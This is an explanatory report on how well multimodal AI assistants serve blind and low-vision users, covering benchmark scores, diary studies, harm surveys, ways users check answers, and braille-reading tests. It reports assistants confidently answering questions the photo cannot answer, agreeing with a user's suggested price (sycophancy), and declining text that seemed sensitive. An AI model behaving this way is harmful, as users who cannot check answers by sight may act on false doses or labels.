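*Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users* (Karamolegkou, Nikandrou and colleagues, 2025) covered a wider range of tasks. This is the Copenhagen research that Hildebrandt reported, done with Heriot-Watt University in Edinburgh. The researchers first surveyed 106 people with visual impairments, recruited online from several countries, and found that 87% used AI for visual help or would consider it. Inaccuracy was a major complaint, and people often said they struggled to tell whether an answer was right.

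The researchers then used five tasks to test twelve small models that anyone can download. One task was reading photographed braille. The other four used photos from VizWiz and videos from ORBIT.

| Task | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Captions for VizWiz photos | 70.9 | 81.0 |
| Captions for photos with cultural content | 47.4 | 76.9 |
| Questions about photos, in English | 40.2 | 75.6 |
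| Questions about photos, in 34 other languages | 16.9 | 44.9 |
| Naming ordinary objects in videos | 52.2 | 69.8 |
| Naming assistive objects in videos | 20.8 | 44.2 |
| Video questions about colour, shape or number | 56.0 | 78.2 |
| Video questions about where things are | 46.3 | 64.1 |
| Questions the video cannot answer | 7.7 | 17.7 |

All scores are out of 100, but the tasks use different scales, so a 75 for captions is not equivalent to a 75 for questions. The caption scores are the least reliable because they come from a measure based on CLIP, a model that Massiceti and colleagues found to be weaker on this kind of photo.

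Language made the largest difference. PaliGemma, a Google model whose training had included English VizWiz data, had the best score in English and the worst in the other languages, falling from 75.6 to 16.9. It often ignored an instruction to reply in the language of the question, so some of this gap reflects a failure of language rather than vision. The translated questions also had errors in about one in six of those that people checked. Even so, Qwen2-VL, the best model in the other languages, scored 17 points lower in them than in English, and it did no better in widely used languages such as Spanish and German than in most of the others. Blind people who speak no English therefore get worse service from these models, which tests in English alone would not show.

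The most common problem with captions of cultural content was that they were true but too general. About a third of the captions the researchers inspected from the two best models had this problem. For example, a model described a photo of a South Korean 500-won coin with a red-crowned crane on it as an elegant coin featuring a bird in flight, which doesn't tell someone sorting foreign change which coin it is.

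The models in that laboratory test were small. *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues, 2026) studied everyday use of a larger one, OpenAI's GPT-4o. Twenty BLV people spent two weeks in late 2024 using an app that described each photo in one sentence and then let them ask questions about it. All were experienced users of such apps, and they produced 551 diary entries.

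The researchers found no hallucination in 91.8% of the opening descriptions, but the answers to follow-up questions were much worse. Of the 549 questions that the photo contained enough information to answer, GPT-4o got 56.6% fully right and 22.2% wholly or partly wrong. Most of the rest got an incomplete answer or none. Questions about text were the most common and led to the most errors, with 34.6% of the answers to them containing false information, such as wrong cooking times and medicine doses.

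A one-sentence description has less room for mistakes than a conversation, which explains some of the difference. The difference also fits the effect of blur, which leaves the general shape of a scene visible but makes small print, such as the text on a tin, unreadable. People's questions were mostly about details that the first description had left out, so a high score for general descriptions is weak evidence that people got what they wanted.

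### Questions the photo cannot answer

From the start, VizWiz has included questions that cannot be answered from the photo, labeled as unanswerable. *Lost in Contrast* (2026) still uses those labels to test whether models abstain. *VIABLE* (2026), a set of tests for assistants that serve blind people, treats a definite answer about a blurred or ambiguous image as a failure in itself.

The last row of the table above shows the twelve-model study's worst result, which came from questions about things that were not in the video. One question was "What does this parcel say?" The video did not contain that information, but a model answered "Amazon".

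The scores on these questions may be a little too harsh. Question writers were allowed to ask, for example, whether a certain object is in the image, with "not enough information" as the only correct answer. If the object is absent, "no" seems just as good. When Karamolegkou and colleagues told the models to say "Not enough information" where necessary, all of them improved, but most still got no more than half of these questions right. The two that improved most also began to use the phrase for questions they could have answered.

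*From Knowing to Abstaining* (He and Chen, 2026) helps explain why this happens. The study used ordinary photos, not ones taken by blind people, and its questions sounded equally reasonable whether or not the photo contained the answer. Three commercial models declined only 16.3% of the unanswerable questions when asked them directly, but identified 94.9% as unanswerable when asked whether each question could be answered. Eight open models declined 11.4% and identified 78.0%.

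The models therefore had much of the information they needed to abstain, but answered anyway. He and Chen could also separate answerable from unanswerable questions fairly well using the numbers inside one open model before it began its reply. They suspect the models answer anyway because training mostly rewards them for producing an answer.

An app could first ask the model whether the photo can answer the user's question, but this check produces false alarms. In He and Chen's test, the commercial models also rejected 31.6% of the questions that the photo could answer. In the diary study, about 12% of questions were unanswerable. If the same rejection rates held there, the check would correctly stop 11 of every 100 questions and wrongly stop 28. Each false alarm could make a blind user retake the photo, and after a few, many people would stop taking the warnings seriously.

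Training models to decide whether to answer works better than asking them to. He and Chen trained two small models to make this decision before starting a reply, and the share of correct decisions rose from under 60% to between 86% and 89%. Models without this training also do poorly on questions about where things are. In *Seeing Isn't Knowing* (2026), some models abstained often but frequently without good reason, while others abstained with better reason but missed most of the cases where they should have abstained. None scored above 55% on both counts.

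In the diary study, GPT-4o abstained on 10.8% of the answerable questions, but often for the wrong reason. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues report that with text, it mostly abstained because the content seemed sensitive, and that when the text was unreadable, it tried to answer anyway and sounded confident.

Garg and colleagues suggest that models should abstain only on the uncertain parts of a description. For the blurred tin, an assistant could answer that it looks like a Great Value product but that the variety is not legible, so the user would know what to photograph again.

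### Newer models and better aim

These product and video tests all used models from 2025 or earlier, and assistants now run on newer ones, so the gap has probably narrowed. GPT-4.1 and Gemini, which were more accurate on clear photos, each lost about 24 points on flawed ones, while Llama lost 42 and Molmo lost 51. In an earlier diary study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, which used older captioning software, only 32% of descriptions got the top mark, compared with 92% in the similar study with GPT-4o. The marking changed between the two studies, so the improvement is smaller than it looks. Phone cameras have also improved since the VizWiz photos were taken, in 2020 or earlier.

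New models can do well on ordinary tests and still describe flawed photos inaccurately. GPT-4.1 was nearly perfect on clear photos but failed on a quarter of the flawed ones. Garg and colleagues have published their dataset, so any developer can test a current model on it. Even a better model won't be able to recover information the camera didn't capture, such as a cooking time.

If camera guidance made every flawed photo in the test clear, and the products in them were as easy to recognise as those in the other photos, GPT-4.1's accuracy on them would rise from about 75% to 98%. The guidance available in March 2025 fell well short of this. Microsoft's Seeing AI beeps to help users bring an object or barcode into view. Of the survey respondents who gave an opinion of the beeps, 14 were positive and 27 were negative or had mixed experiences. One compared them to "a game of hot and cold". Be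 My AI did better, with 26 positive comments out of 47, but it gave advice only after the user had taken the photo, and often did not explain how to fix the fault. Only six of the 86 respondents felt very or extremely confident that they knew why a photo was not good enough.

Even when they succeeded, most respondents needed two or three photos to identify a product, and nearly half said the whole process took two to four minutes. Guided Vision, a setting Google added to its Gemini Live app in October 2026, gives aiming instructions as the camera moves, which is much closer to what respondents asked for.

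Guidance also helps only if the user can follow it. Some respondents had other disabilities that made it hard to hold a phone steady or turn it precisely, and they avoided blur partly by controlling their breathing. Garg and colleagues conclude that developers should first make models work with bad photos rather than rely on disabled people to take good ones.

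## Who is harmed when a description is wrong?

The American Foundation for the Blind's survey provides the most direct comparison of harm. Hanuschock and Silverman report that 61 of the 290 blind and low-vision people who used AI to describe images or read text (21%) said one of its mistakes had hurt them. So did 14 of the 168 sighted users with another disability (8%) and 15 of the 164 with no disability (9%).

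One respondent used an AI tool to read and fill in tax forms that did not work with a screen reader. The tool gave information that would have caused serious filing mistakes if the respondent had not checked with a person. Another respondent asked for the directions on a tube of skin medicine, and the AI answered "chew 4 tablets 2 times per day".

Both people caught the error before acting on it, but the second no longer uses AI for such tasks and now has to find someone to read the label. Errors like these are the easiest to report because they are easy to notice. Chewing an ointment is obviously wrong, but a dose of 200 mg in place of 100 mg sounds ordinary, and Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues found GPT-4o making mistakes of that kind in their diary study.

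Of all 622 users in the survey, 65% rated the descriptions "mostly" or "extremely" accurate. Disabled users, nearly two-thirds of whom were BLV, gave these ratings more often than nondisabled users did (68% against 59%), even though they reported more harm. Perhaps people who use a tool every day learn what it does well and stick to that. Or perhaps they notice fewer of its mistakes because they cannot check the descriptions by sight.

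### Harm per person and harm per use

Blind and low-vision people use AI description far more than sighted people do, so part of the difference in harm may come only from how often they use it. In the same way, someone who drives to work every day will probably have more accidents over the years than an equally good driver who takes the car out once a month.

| | BLV users (290) | Sighted users (332) |
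|---|---|---|
| Reported a mistake that hurt them | 21% | 9% |
| Use description at least daily | 51% | 9% |
| Use it weekly | 36% | 28% |
| Use it less than weekly | 15% | 73% |

A rough way to allow for this is to count daily use as 365 uses a year, weekly use as 52 and anything rarer as 12:

BLV users: 0.51 × 365 + 0.36 × 52 + 0.15 × 12 ≈ 207 uses a year

Sighted users: 0.09 × 365 + 0.28 × 52 + 0.73 × 12 ≈ 56 uses a year

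BLV users then have about 3.7 times as much exposure to mistakes as sighted users, but report harm only about 2.4 times as often, a ratio of 0.65. On these figures, a single description is no more likely to hurt a BLV user than a sighted one, and may be about a third less likely.

The frequency figures add up to 110% for sighted users and 102% for BLV users, so at least one set must be wrong. Scaling each column to 100% raises the exposure ratio to 4.0. Counting the rarest use as once a fortnight instead of once a month lowers it to 3.1, which is still above the harm ratio of 2.4. The true exposure ratio may be higher, because "daily" also covers people who use description ten times a day, and they are probably mostly BLV. The harm ratio is less certain, because only 90 people in the whole sample reported harm. Its true value could plausibly lie anywhere between 1.6 and 3.6.

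Another problem is that a person harmed five times counts only once, which hides more harm among heavy users, but this matters little. If every use carried the same chance of harm for everyone, and that chance was just large enough to produce the 9% among sighted users, about 31% of BLV users would have reported harm at least once, but only 21% did.

The same method can be applied to the report's data on deaf and hard-of-hearing people. They use AI captions about 2.2 times as often as hearing people and reported harm from caption errors about 2.7 times as often. Harm per use is therefore slightly higher for the people who cannot check the captions, so the calculation does not always favour the technology. However, only 13 deaf and hard-of-hearing users reported any harm, so the difference could easily be chance.

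BLV people have difficulty checking descriptions by eye, and some use AI for riskier tasks. Both factors should raise the harm per use as well as the harm per person. If harm per use really is no higher, something must be offsetting these factors. BLV users may be more careful, or most of their extra uses may be trivial, such as finding out which tin is the soup. Or they may be being harmed without knowing it.

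Harm per use is the right measure of whether an answer is riskier when a blind person receives it. The one-in-five figure is more relevant to someone deciding how far to rely on an assistant. A blind person who used the tool less to bring that figure down to the sighted level would also give up the information it provides.

### Errors that go unnoticed

The calculation includes only harm that people knew about and traced to the AI. A fairly modest number of missing cases would change the result. If BLV users failed to recognise about one in three of the harms that sighted users would have recognised, the two groups' harm per use would be equal. If they failed to recognise half, BLV users' harm per use would be about 1.3 times that of sighted users.

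*Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (Chen, Iyer and Pavel, 2025) cites earlier research in which blind and low-vision people noticed only about half of the errors made by object-recognition software. It also cites a finding that they are more likely than sighted evaluators to judge models' wrong answers plausible. Users who miss an error may still discover its effects later, as when they open the wrong tin, but someone who takes the wrong dose of a medicine may feel unwell and never connect it with the app.

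The diary study gives a better idea of how common errors are in ordinary use. Participants asked follow-up questions in 68% of their entries, usually to get a small detail or have text read out word for word. They asked about medicines, allergens and whether food was cooked. More than a fifth of the questions that the photos could answer got a reply containing something false.

Participants also rated how much they trusted the information on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 3.76, and they gave a rating of 1 or 2 to 26 of the 446 entries they completed (6%). This share is only roughly comparable with the share of false replies, because each rating covered a whole entry and some entries contained no question. Even so, participants must have given a rating of 3 or higher to many entries that contained wrong answers.

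The low ratings mostly came when something immediately contradicted the answer. One participant asked whether there was any blue mould on a piece of cheese, and the app answered that none was visible, but a friend nearby could see it. Another followed the app's directions to a button on a car stereo and did not find it there. Someone else got the wrong seat number on a plane, which caused confusion during boarding. A misread cooking time might be harder to notice, because it might only make dinner disappointing and the cook might blame the recipe.

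These users were experienced, and the researchers had told them not to make critical decisions based on the app's answers alone, so a beginner might fare worse. But experience can also increase the risk. One participant gradually stopped checking answers after many had proved right. That is sensible with a tool that is usually right, but it makes the person less likely to catch the next mistake.

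### How blind users check an answer

*Say It My Way* (Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a University of Maryland study, followed 11 blind people as they used Be My AI. Each participant tried five tasks in a laboratory, such as finding an exit door and picking out a box of soup. The participants then used the app at home for ten days, sent in 363 exchanges in total, and later went through them with the researchers.

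How people checked an answer depended on what they had asked. To check where something was, they could walk over and touch it. One woman found the exit door partly with her cane and called the process "a tag team effort" between her and the app. To check colours, especially black, grey and navy, one participant asked the same question several times and wanted to hear the same answer each time. Others put the photo through a second app. Most of those who discussed medicines wanted a sighted person to check. The Be My AI users whom Xie and colleagues interviewed also used sound and their memory of where things were.

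Touch is the best of these checks because it doesn't depend on the model, though users can't read an expiry date by touch. In the diary study, the app described a printer as having braille markings while a man was setting it up, and he correctly disputed this.

The Maryland participants checked text least. They generally accepted what the app read out if it fitted what they expected, and checked further only for things like medicine labels and medical reports. One assumed that the app "would not invent information" that was not on a package. Yet GPT-4o made more errors with text than with anything else in the diary study, and a model's guess at a blurred label tends to match what the user expects. A user who checks only whether an answer sounds right will notice the tablets on the tube of ointment but not a believable but wrong cooking time.

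The Maryland diaries include some errors that users caught and others that they accepted. When the app gave the expiry date on a bag of salad as February 2024, the woman who had asked knew the salad couldn't be that old. But a few people accepted wrong readings of microwave panels and washing machine dials, where the layout was complicated and they had no easy way to check.

Participants in the Maryland study considered most of their exchanges successful, including 83% of the 302 in which they asked a normal number of follow-up questions after the first description. In the diary study, GPT-4o got only a little over half of the answerable questions fully right. Some of the difference is real, since an exchange can end well after two bad answers and a better photo. When the first photo had missed the information or made it unreadable, 66% of exchanges succeeded after further photos. But the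 Maryland participants judged success by their own satisfaction, while the diary study's researchers checked the answers against the photos, so the Maryland figure can include mistakes that users never discovered.

The Maryland diaries also help explain why harm per use might be no higher for blind people. Participants were in a familiar place in 87.9% of the exchanges and not in a hurry in 84.8%. Several would not use the app to get around, and one avoided using it in the street because it would distract her from her surroundings. If BLV users in general are this selective, they keep the risk down partly by not using the assistant. This would look like safety in the survey, but it would also mean that they use the assistant least where help might matter most.

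### When a second opinion is worth having

Asking an assistant to confirm a suggested answer can be a weak check. In a supermarket, Be My AI gave the price of a dog bed as $699.90. The participant asked whether the price was $69.99, and the app agreed. That price was correct, but Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues could not tell whether the model had checked the image again or just repeated his suggestion. Models have a known tendency to agree with the user, called sycophancy. The app might also have agreed to $59.99 if he had suggested it. Repeating the original question without suggesting an answer is a better test.

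Asking an assistant to confirm something is also a poor check because the answer may not be fully correct. In the diary study, 104 of the questions asked for confirmation, for example that a face mask was on properly. GPT-4o gave fully correct answers to 68.3% of them, which was better than its overall record.

Trying a second app works well only if the two apps make different mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of two apps misreads one label in five. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on one label in 25, and they will seldom agree on the same wrong reading. If both run on the same model, the second app may just repeat the first one's error. This is a real possibility, because Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues note that Be My AI and Seeing AI both use models like GPT-4V. A user who compares those two has every reason to feel thorough and may have learned very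 little. (Asking one app the same question three times has the same weakness.)

Chen and colleagues built a tool that compares AI descriptions of a photo for the user. It sends the photo to three models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, three times each. Another model then breaks the nine descriptions into single claims, groups those about the same thing, and summarizes where the descriptions agree, where they disagree, and what only one mentions. It also writes a longer description that keeps the alternatives. For example, it might say that a table has a marble top according to five of the nine descriptions and a glass top according to three.

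They tested this with 15 blind or low-vision people, all regular screen-reader users who had used AI description before. The nine images were chosen to be difficult: some were blurred or badly framed, some were maps and charts, and some called for an opinion, such as whether an outfit matched. Each participant got one ordinary description for three of the images, the full list of nine descriptions for another three, and the summary with the longer description for the other three. Participants had up to four minutes per image to point out anything unreliable, and then rated the reliability of what they had heard from 1 to 7.

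| | One description | List of nine | Summary and longer description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims flagged per image | 0.53 | 2.24 | 2.62 |
| False claims correctly flagged, in total | 7 | 42 | 63 |
| Sound claims wrongly flagged, in total | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Average reliability rating | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |

When people had only one description of an image, they rarely noticed errors. In 45 readings of difficult images, they found seven false claims in total. Their most common objection was that a description lacked detail, which is a reasonable complaint but has little to do with accuracy. Tone misled them too. One participant thought a description of a chart was very reliable because it contained no "perhaps" or "there may be", but that description was among those with the most factual errors.

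Participants' general opinion of the technology did not protect them either. Before the test, they rated the reliability of AI descriptions at 4.56 out of 7. They then rated the single descriptions at 5.78, although the researchers had picked images that are hard for models to describe. People can know that these systems make mistakes and still believe a fluent description.

The improvement with nine descriptions is large, but the raw counts overstate it. Nine descriptions contain more false claims than one, so there were more to find, and the study reports how many errors people caught but not what share they missed. The images were also hard, so lower trust was the right response, but the same tool might make people doubt a good description of a clear photo. There was a hint of this in the test when one participant flagged a correct statement about Romania on a map because only some of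 the models mentioned it.

Agreement among models can also mislead. Three of four models mistook the photo of Sprite Zero for Pepsi Zero, so a summary of their answers would have shown a majority for the wrong drink. Comparing models exposes mistakes when their answers differ, but it can make a shared mistake more convincing.

Fourteen of the 15 participants preferred variations to a single description, and 11 ranked the short summary first. Almost everyone found the full list too much to take in, since a screen-reader user has to hear nine descriptions in turn and remember how they differed. Even the summary takes longer to hear than a single description. Participants mostly wanted it for information such as medical details, a stock price or the path of a tornado, and would be unlikely to listen to it just to identify a tin of soup.

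### Building the check into the assistant

An assistant could do more of this work before it answers. According to the University of Maryland's Institute for Advanced Computer Studies, students at the university have built a prototype called VerifAI, which runs checks in the background and can ask for a clearer photo when an answer might otherwise be wrong. These requests help only if the assistant rarely asks for a new photo it doesn't need.

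Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues propose nine behaviours for a good visual assistant, based on their participants' comments and earlier research. Four relate directly to undetected errors. The assistant should say how sure it is, give its best guess with a warning instead of leaving uncertain things out, explain how to take a better photo, and refer the user to another person or tool when it can't help. The other five would make answers more useful. The assistant should find out the user's goal, agree on how much detail to give, adapt to the person and the situation, keep to neutral facts, and point out private information in the picture. Nobody in the study tried an assistant that followed all nine.

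Best guesses are the most debatable item. Participants wanted them, and one complained that the app would not even estimate someone's eye colour. But any guess could be wrong, so the proposal depends on warnings that help users decide what to check. An assistant can't provide that help if it attaches the same caution to everything.

Two of the paper's examples show the difference between a useful warning and a useless one. In one, the assistant is moderately confident that some fruit is ripe and suggests checking its softness and smell before eating it, which a blind person can do at once. In the other, it identifies a chocolate cake and tells the user to check the nutritional label for allergens such as nuts. The label is in print, so the user has to take another photo and ask the same assistant to read it.

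## Can assistants read and write typed braille?

Typed braille, unlike a blurred photo, reaches the model with every character intact, but the model still has to know what the characters stand for. In the largest test so far, the best model read Grade 1 braille almost as well as print but did much worse with Grade 2, the form that experienced readers use. Most of the other models failed at both.

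Many braille readers will never need a model to read or write braille, because their screen reader converts what they type on a braille keyboard to ordinary text before it reaches the model, then converts the reply back into braille for the display. A model's knowledge of braille matters when the chat itself contains braille. Someone might upload a chapter of a braille textbook, paste in notes taken in braille, or ask for the text of a braille label for a medicine bottle.

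### One sentence in Braille ASCII

Braille ASCII writes each six-dot cell as one ordinary keyboard character. Braille Ready Format (BRF) files, which hold books and documents already in braille, use this code. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *BrailleBench*, give an arithmetic problem that begins "Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs per day." In Grade 1 the sentence is

`,janet's ducks lay #af eggs per day4`

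and in Grade 2 it is

`,janet's ducks lay #af e7s p} "d4`

| Print | Grade 1 | Grade 2 | How to read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Janet's | `,janet's` | `,janet's` | The comma is the capital sign, which makes the next letter a capital |
| ducks lay | `ducks lay` | `ducks lay` | The letters stand for themselves |
| 16 | `#af` | `#af` | # is the number sign. After it, a to i mean 1 to 9 and j means 0 |
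| eggs | `eggs` | `e7s` | 7 between letters means "gg" |
| per | `per` | `p}` | } means "er" |
| day. | `day4` | `"d4` | A quotation mark before d makes "day", and 4 is the full stop |

A sighted person can nearly read the Grade 1 version, because letters usually stand for themselves. The other characters only represent dot patterns. Braille readers number the dots 1 to 3 down the left column and 4 to 6 down the right. The typed 4 represents dots 2, 5 and 6, which make a full stop. A model that reads the sentence as print will mistake the full stop for a 4 and miss the number 16.

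In Grade 2, the meaning of a character also depends on its position. The character `1` is a comma at the end of a word, as in `old}1` ("older,"), but means "ea" inside a word, as in `br1kfa/` ("breakfast", where the slash means "st"). A `7` on its own means "were".

### Other ways to store the same cells

A computer can also store braille as Unicode characters or as dot numbers. The Grade 2 word for "eggs" looks like this in the three encodings:

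| Encoding | "eggs" in Grade 2 |
|---|---|
| Braille ASCII | `e7s` |
| Unicode braille | ⠑⠶⠎ |
| Dot numbers | `15-2356-234` |

Unicode is the standard that gives every character in the world's writing systems a number. Its braille block runs from U+2800 to U+28FF (Langtree, 2025, *Braille Conversion Chart*). The block covers both six-dot and eight-dot cells, so it has 2⁸ = 256 patterns.

These differences matter because of the tokenizer, a program that cuts text into pieces called tokens before the model processes it. A common English word is often a single token, and the model has learned what that token means from a huge number of sentences containing it.

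The tokenizer can treat "ducks" in Braille ASCII just as it does in print. But `p}` and `"d4` look more like computer code than words, and the tokenizer may join a character to the wrong neighbour. A Unicode braille character takes up three bytes, and a tokenizer with no token for the whole character must split it. The three cells for "eggs" can then become as many as nine tokens, each with very little meaning of its own.

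Dot numbers use only digits and separators, which any tokenizer can handle, but they take 11 characters to write three cells. Some tokenizers also group digits in threes. They would split 2356 into 235 and 6, so the tokens would no longer line up with the cells.

### Why a braille reply can turn into gibberish

If a model replies with the Grade 2 sentence about the ducks to a user with a braille display, the screen reader treats the reply as print and translates it into braille again. It treats the capital sign as a printed comma and turns it into a braille comma. It turns the final 4 into a number sign followed by d, which is how braille writes the digit. The user reads "comma, janet's ducks lay, hash, af", which accurately reproduces the typed characters but is useless as a sentence.

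The Braille Authority of North America (BANA), which sets braille standards, wants every screen reader to have a setting that prevents this. BANA's *Importance of "No Translation" Option for Braille in Screen Reading Software* (2025) explains that the setting sends each character straight to the display as the cell it stands for. BANA does not want it to be the default, because ordinary text would then appear with unfamiliar signs for common punctuation.

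That makes the setting awkward in a chat, where the user's question, the buttons and any introduction to the reply are all in print. The user has to turn translation off to read the braille and on again for everything else. An assistant could avoid the problem by supplying a BRF file to open separately. If the user only wants to read an answer, an ordinary print reply is better, because the screen reader already handles print.

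### The BrailleBench test

Another test called BrailleBench uses photographed braille, so the name BrailleBench (Clemson), after the lead researchers' university, is clearer for the one by Zhang and colleagues. It has 5,570 questions from five existing tests:

- 1,319 school arithmetic problems
- 30 problems from a mathematics competition, AIME 2024
- 1,221 multiple-choice questions about common sense
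- 3,000 questions that require several facts, half from HotpotQA and half from 2WikiMultiHopQA, such as which of two named people is older

The researchers converted every question into both grades with liblouis, an open-source program that translates print to braille and back using fixed rules. They used no braille written by AI, and human experts reviewed the conversions. The braille followed Unified English Braille (UEB), the standard in English-speaking countries since 2016.

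Each model answered the questions in seven settings. One used print throughout. Two had the question in Grade 1 or Grade 2 braille and the answer in print, and two had the question in print and the answer in Grade 1 or Grade 2. The last two used the same grade of braille for both. The instructions stayed in English and told the model which kind of braille to expect or produce. This is a paired test because only the form of each question changes between settings. The models had no decoding key, worked examples or way to look anything up.

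To mark a braille answer, the researchers checked that it was not obviously print, then used liblouis to convert it back to print and compared the result with the correct answer. Blank replies and refusals scored zero.

The strongest of the six models was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. These are its scores, in per cent:

| Question and answer | Arithmetic | Competition maths | Common sense | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
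|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Print, print | 97.3 | 100.0 | 88.6 | 40.0 | 46.7 |
| Grade 1, print | 89.8 | 90.0 | 86.9 | 38.8 | 49.5 |
| Grade 2, print | 67.9 | 76.7 | 34.6 | 12.0 | 6.9 |
| Print, Grade 1 | 91.7 | 43.3 | 55.0 | 28.5 | 40.0 |
| Print, Grade 2 | 86.0 | 53.3 | 46.5 | 25.3 | 27.3 |
| Grade 1, Grade 1 | 86.3 | 73.3 | 23.3 | 42.3 | 57.8 |
| Grade 2, Grade 2 | 63.5 | 50.0 | 14.4 | 9.4 | 6.5 |

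Opus scored an average of 3.5 points lower across the five sets when reading Grade 1 braille, and 34.9 points lower when reading Grade 2. The Grade 2 drop was 54 points in common sense and smaller in mathematics. Numbers are written the same way in both grades, but Grade 2 contracts many everyday words. The competition results are the least certain because that set has only 30 problems, each worth more than three points.

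Opus could also follow some instructions written in braille. In a smaller test using the first 100 arithmetic problems, putting the instructions in braille too lowered its score from 89 to 73 with Grade 1 and from 63 to 44 with Grade 2. On the competition problems, its score fell from 77 to zero.

The five weaker models did far worse. With answers in print, they scored as follows:

| Model | Arithmetic: print | Grade 1 | Grade 2 | Common sense: print | Grade 1 | Grade 2 |
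|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 96.2 | 35.6 | 11.7 | 81.7 | 30.9 | 24.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 95.1 | 7.3 | about 4 | 80.4 | 8.9 | 4.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 94.7 | 13.0 | 7.7 | 83.5 | 57.1 | 17.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.9 | 4.6 | 1.4 | 43.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 69.4 | 2.4 | 1.4 | 37.4 | 9.6 | 1.5 |

Haiku, Llama 3.3 and Qwen3 32B are almost as good as Opus at arithmetic in print, so a braille reader could not tell from their print scores that these models have trouble with braille.

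Some of these scores are too low for misreading alone to explain. The commonsense questions have five choices, so random guessing would get about 20% right, but Llama 3.1 8B got 0.2% when the questions were in Grade 1 braille. It must usually have failed to give any of the choices in the expected form, so the score is weak evidence of how much of the questions it understood.

The scores for writing braille have the opposite problem. When Haiku had to answer in Grade 1, it got 75.3% of the commonsense questions right but only 5.0% of the arithmetic problems, probably because it often answered in ordinary English. The answer "bank" is the same in print and in both grades of braille, so the marking program accepts it either way. The answer to the problem about Janet's ducks is 18, which must be written as `#ah`, so a model gets no credit for the printed number. Arithmetic is therefore a better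 test of whether a model can write braille, and Opus did well on it, scoring 91.7% in Grade 1 and 86.0% in Grade 2.

### Where the reading goes wrong

To find out what the models could decode, Zhang and colleagues dropped the questions and asked five of the models simply to turn braille into print. Each model transcribed 446 items, from single characters to sentences. The sentence scores in this table ignore punctuation:

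| Model | Numbers, Grade 1 | Sentences, Grade 1 | Contracted words, Grade 2 | Sentences, Grade 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 97% | 88% | 72% | 28% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33% | 70% | 35% | 10% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13% | 56% | 23% | 4% |
| Qwen3 32B | 37% | 72% | 16% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10% | 46% | 9% | 4% |

Numbers were the main weakness in Grade 1. Llama 3.3 transcribed every uncontracted Grade 1 word correctly but only 13% of the numbers. It could presumably follow the story about Janet and her ducks but get the number of eggs wrong. In braille, a number sign turns the letters after it into digits until the number ends, and the weaker models often failed to apply this rule.

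Small errors add up in Grade 2. A model that reads each word correctly 90% of the time, with unrelated errors, will get every word right in only 28% of twelve-word sentences (0.9¹² ≈ 0.28). Opus transcribed only 28% of Grade 2 sentences correctly but solved 68% of the Grade 2 arithmetic problems, possibly because it needed only part of the text. For example, in a problem about Janet selling her eggs at the farmers' market, a model that misreads "farmers" can still work out that she makes $18.

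Someone who asks an assistant to read a letter aloud has no such margin for error, because misreading a name or a "not" can change what the letter says. The transcription scores are a better guide for this use than the arithmetic scores.

The researchers also gave the models a reference sheet of braille letters, signs, punctuation and common contractions. On the first 100 arithmetic problems in Grade 1, the sheet raised Haiku's score from 34 to 73, Llama 3.3's from 9 to 46 and Qwen3 32B's from 14 to 47. Opus rose from 89 to 97, about its level in print. An app could add such a sheet to every request that contains Grade 1 braille, at almost no cost.

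The sheet gave little consistent help with commonsense questions, or with Grade 2, where a list of signs doesn't show which meaning applies. Haiku's score on Grade 2 arithmetic rose from 9 to 47, but Opus's fell from 63 to 30. Opus's score on Grade 2 commonsense questions also fell, from 32 to 2. Seeing the sheet seems unlikely to have made Opus worse at understanding braille.

### Blank replies and scores of zero

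Opus often gave no answer at all to a question in Grade 2. The last column of this table divides its score by the share of questions that got a reply:

| Questions in Grade 2, answers in print | Blank replies | Score on all questions | Score when it replied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 12.1% | 67.9% | 77% |
| Competition maths | 20.0% | 76.7% | 96% |
| Common sense | 54.7% | 34.6% | 76% |
| HotpotQA | 64.9% | 12.0% | 34% |
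| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 71.6% | 6.9% | 24% |

Blank replies account for most of the fall in Opus's common-sense score, from 88.6% in print to 34.6% in braille. When Opus did reply, it was right about 76% of the time. It would probably have scored lower than that if it had answered every question, because the ones it left blank may have been harder to read. Even so, the 34.6% score counts blank replies and wrong answers the same way, although a user will notice a blank reply and may not notice a wrong answer.

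One possible cause is the limit on reply length, which was 4,096 tokens for the competition problems and 1,024 for everything else. Opus's average reply to a commonsense question grew from 25 units in print to 519 when it had to decode Grade 2. The units are probably characters, because the average for Grade 2 arithmetic was 1,518, which is above the 1,024-token limit.

However, a reply that reaches the limit should be cut off partway, not blank. The limit could produce a blank only if the model used all of it on reasoning that the user does not see. The competition problems had a limit four times as high and still produced blanks, but only six, and these problems need more working than school arithmetic.

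Moderation is another possible cause. A safety filter might block text such as `%e eats ?ree` ("she eats three") because it looks like a coded message. This would fit the finding that the reference sheet made results worse, since a cipher with its key attached may look even more suspicious. It fits the arithmetic results less well, because those problems look just as scrambled and nearly nine in ten got a reply.

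The results for other encodings are even stranger. These are the scores on the first 100 commonsense questions in Grade 1:

| Model | Braille ASCII | Unicode braille | Dot numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 86 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28 | 19 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11 | 2 | 0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 54 | 23 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Opus scored zero on every set of questions in Unicode braille, in both grades. Haiku, a smaller model from the same company, got as many as 29 out of 100. Even if Opus could not read the braille at all, it would have got about 20 of these commonsense questions right by guessing among the five options, so it must have either not answered or answered in a form that the marking program rejected. A tokenizer that splits the characters badly could make a model misread them, but it would not stop the model from choosing an option.

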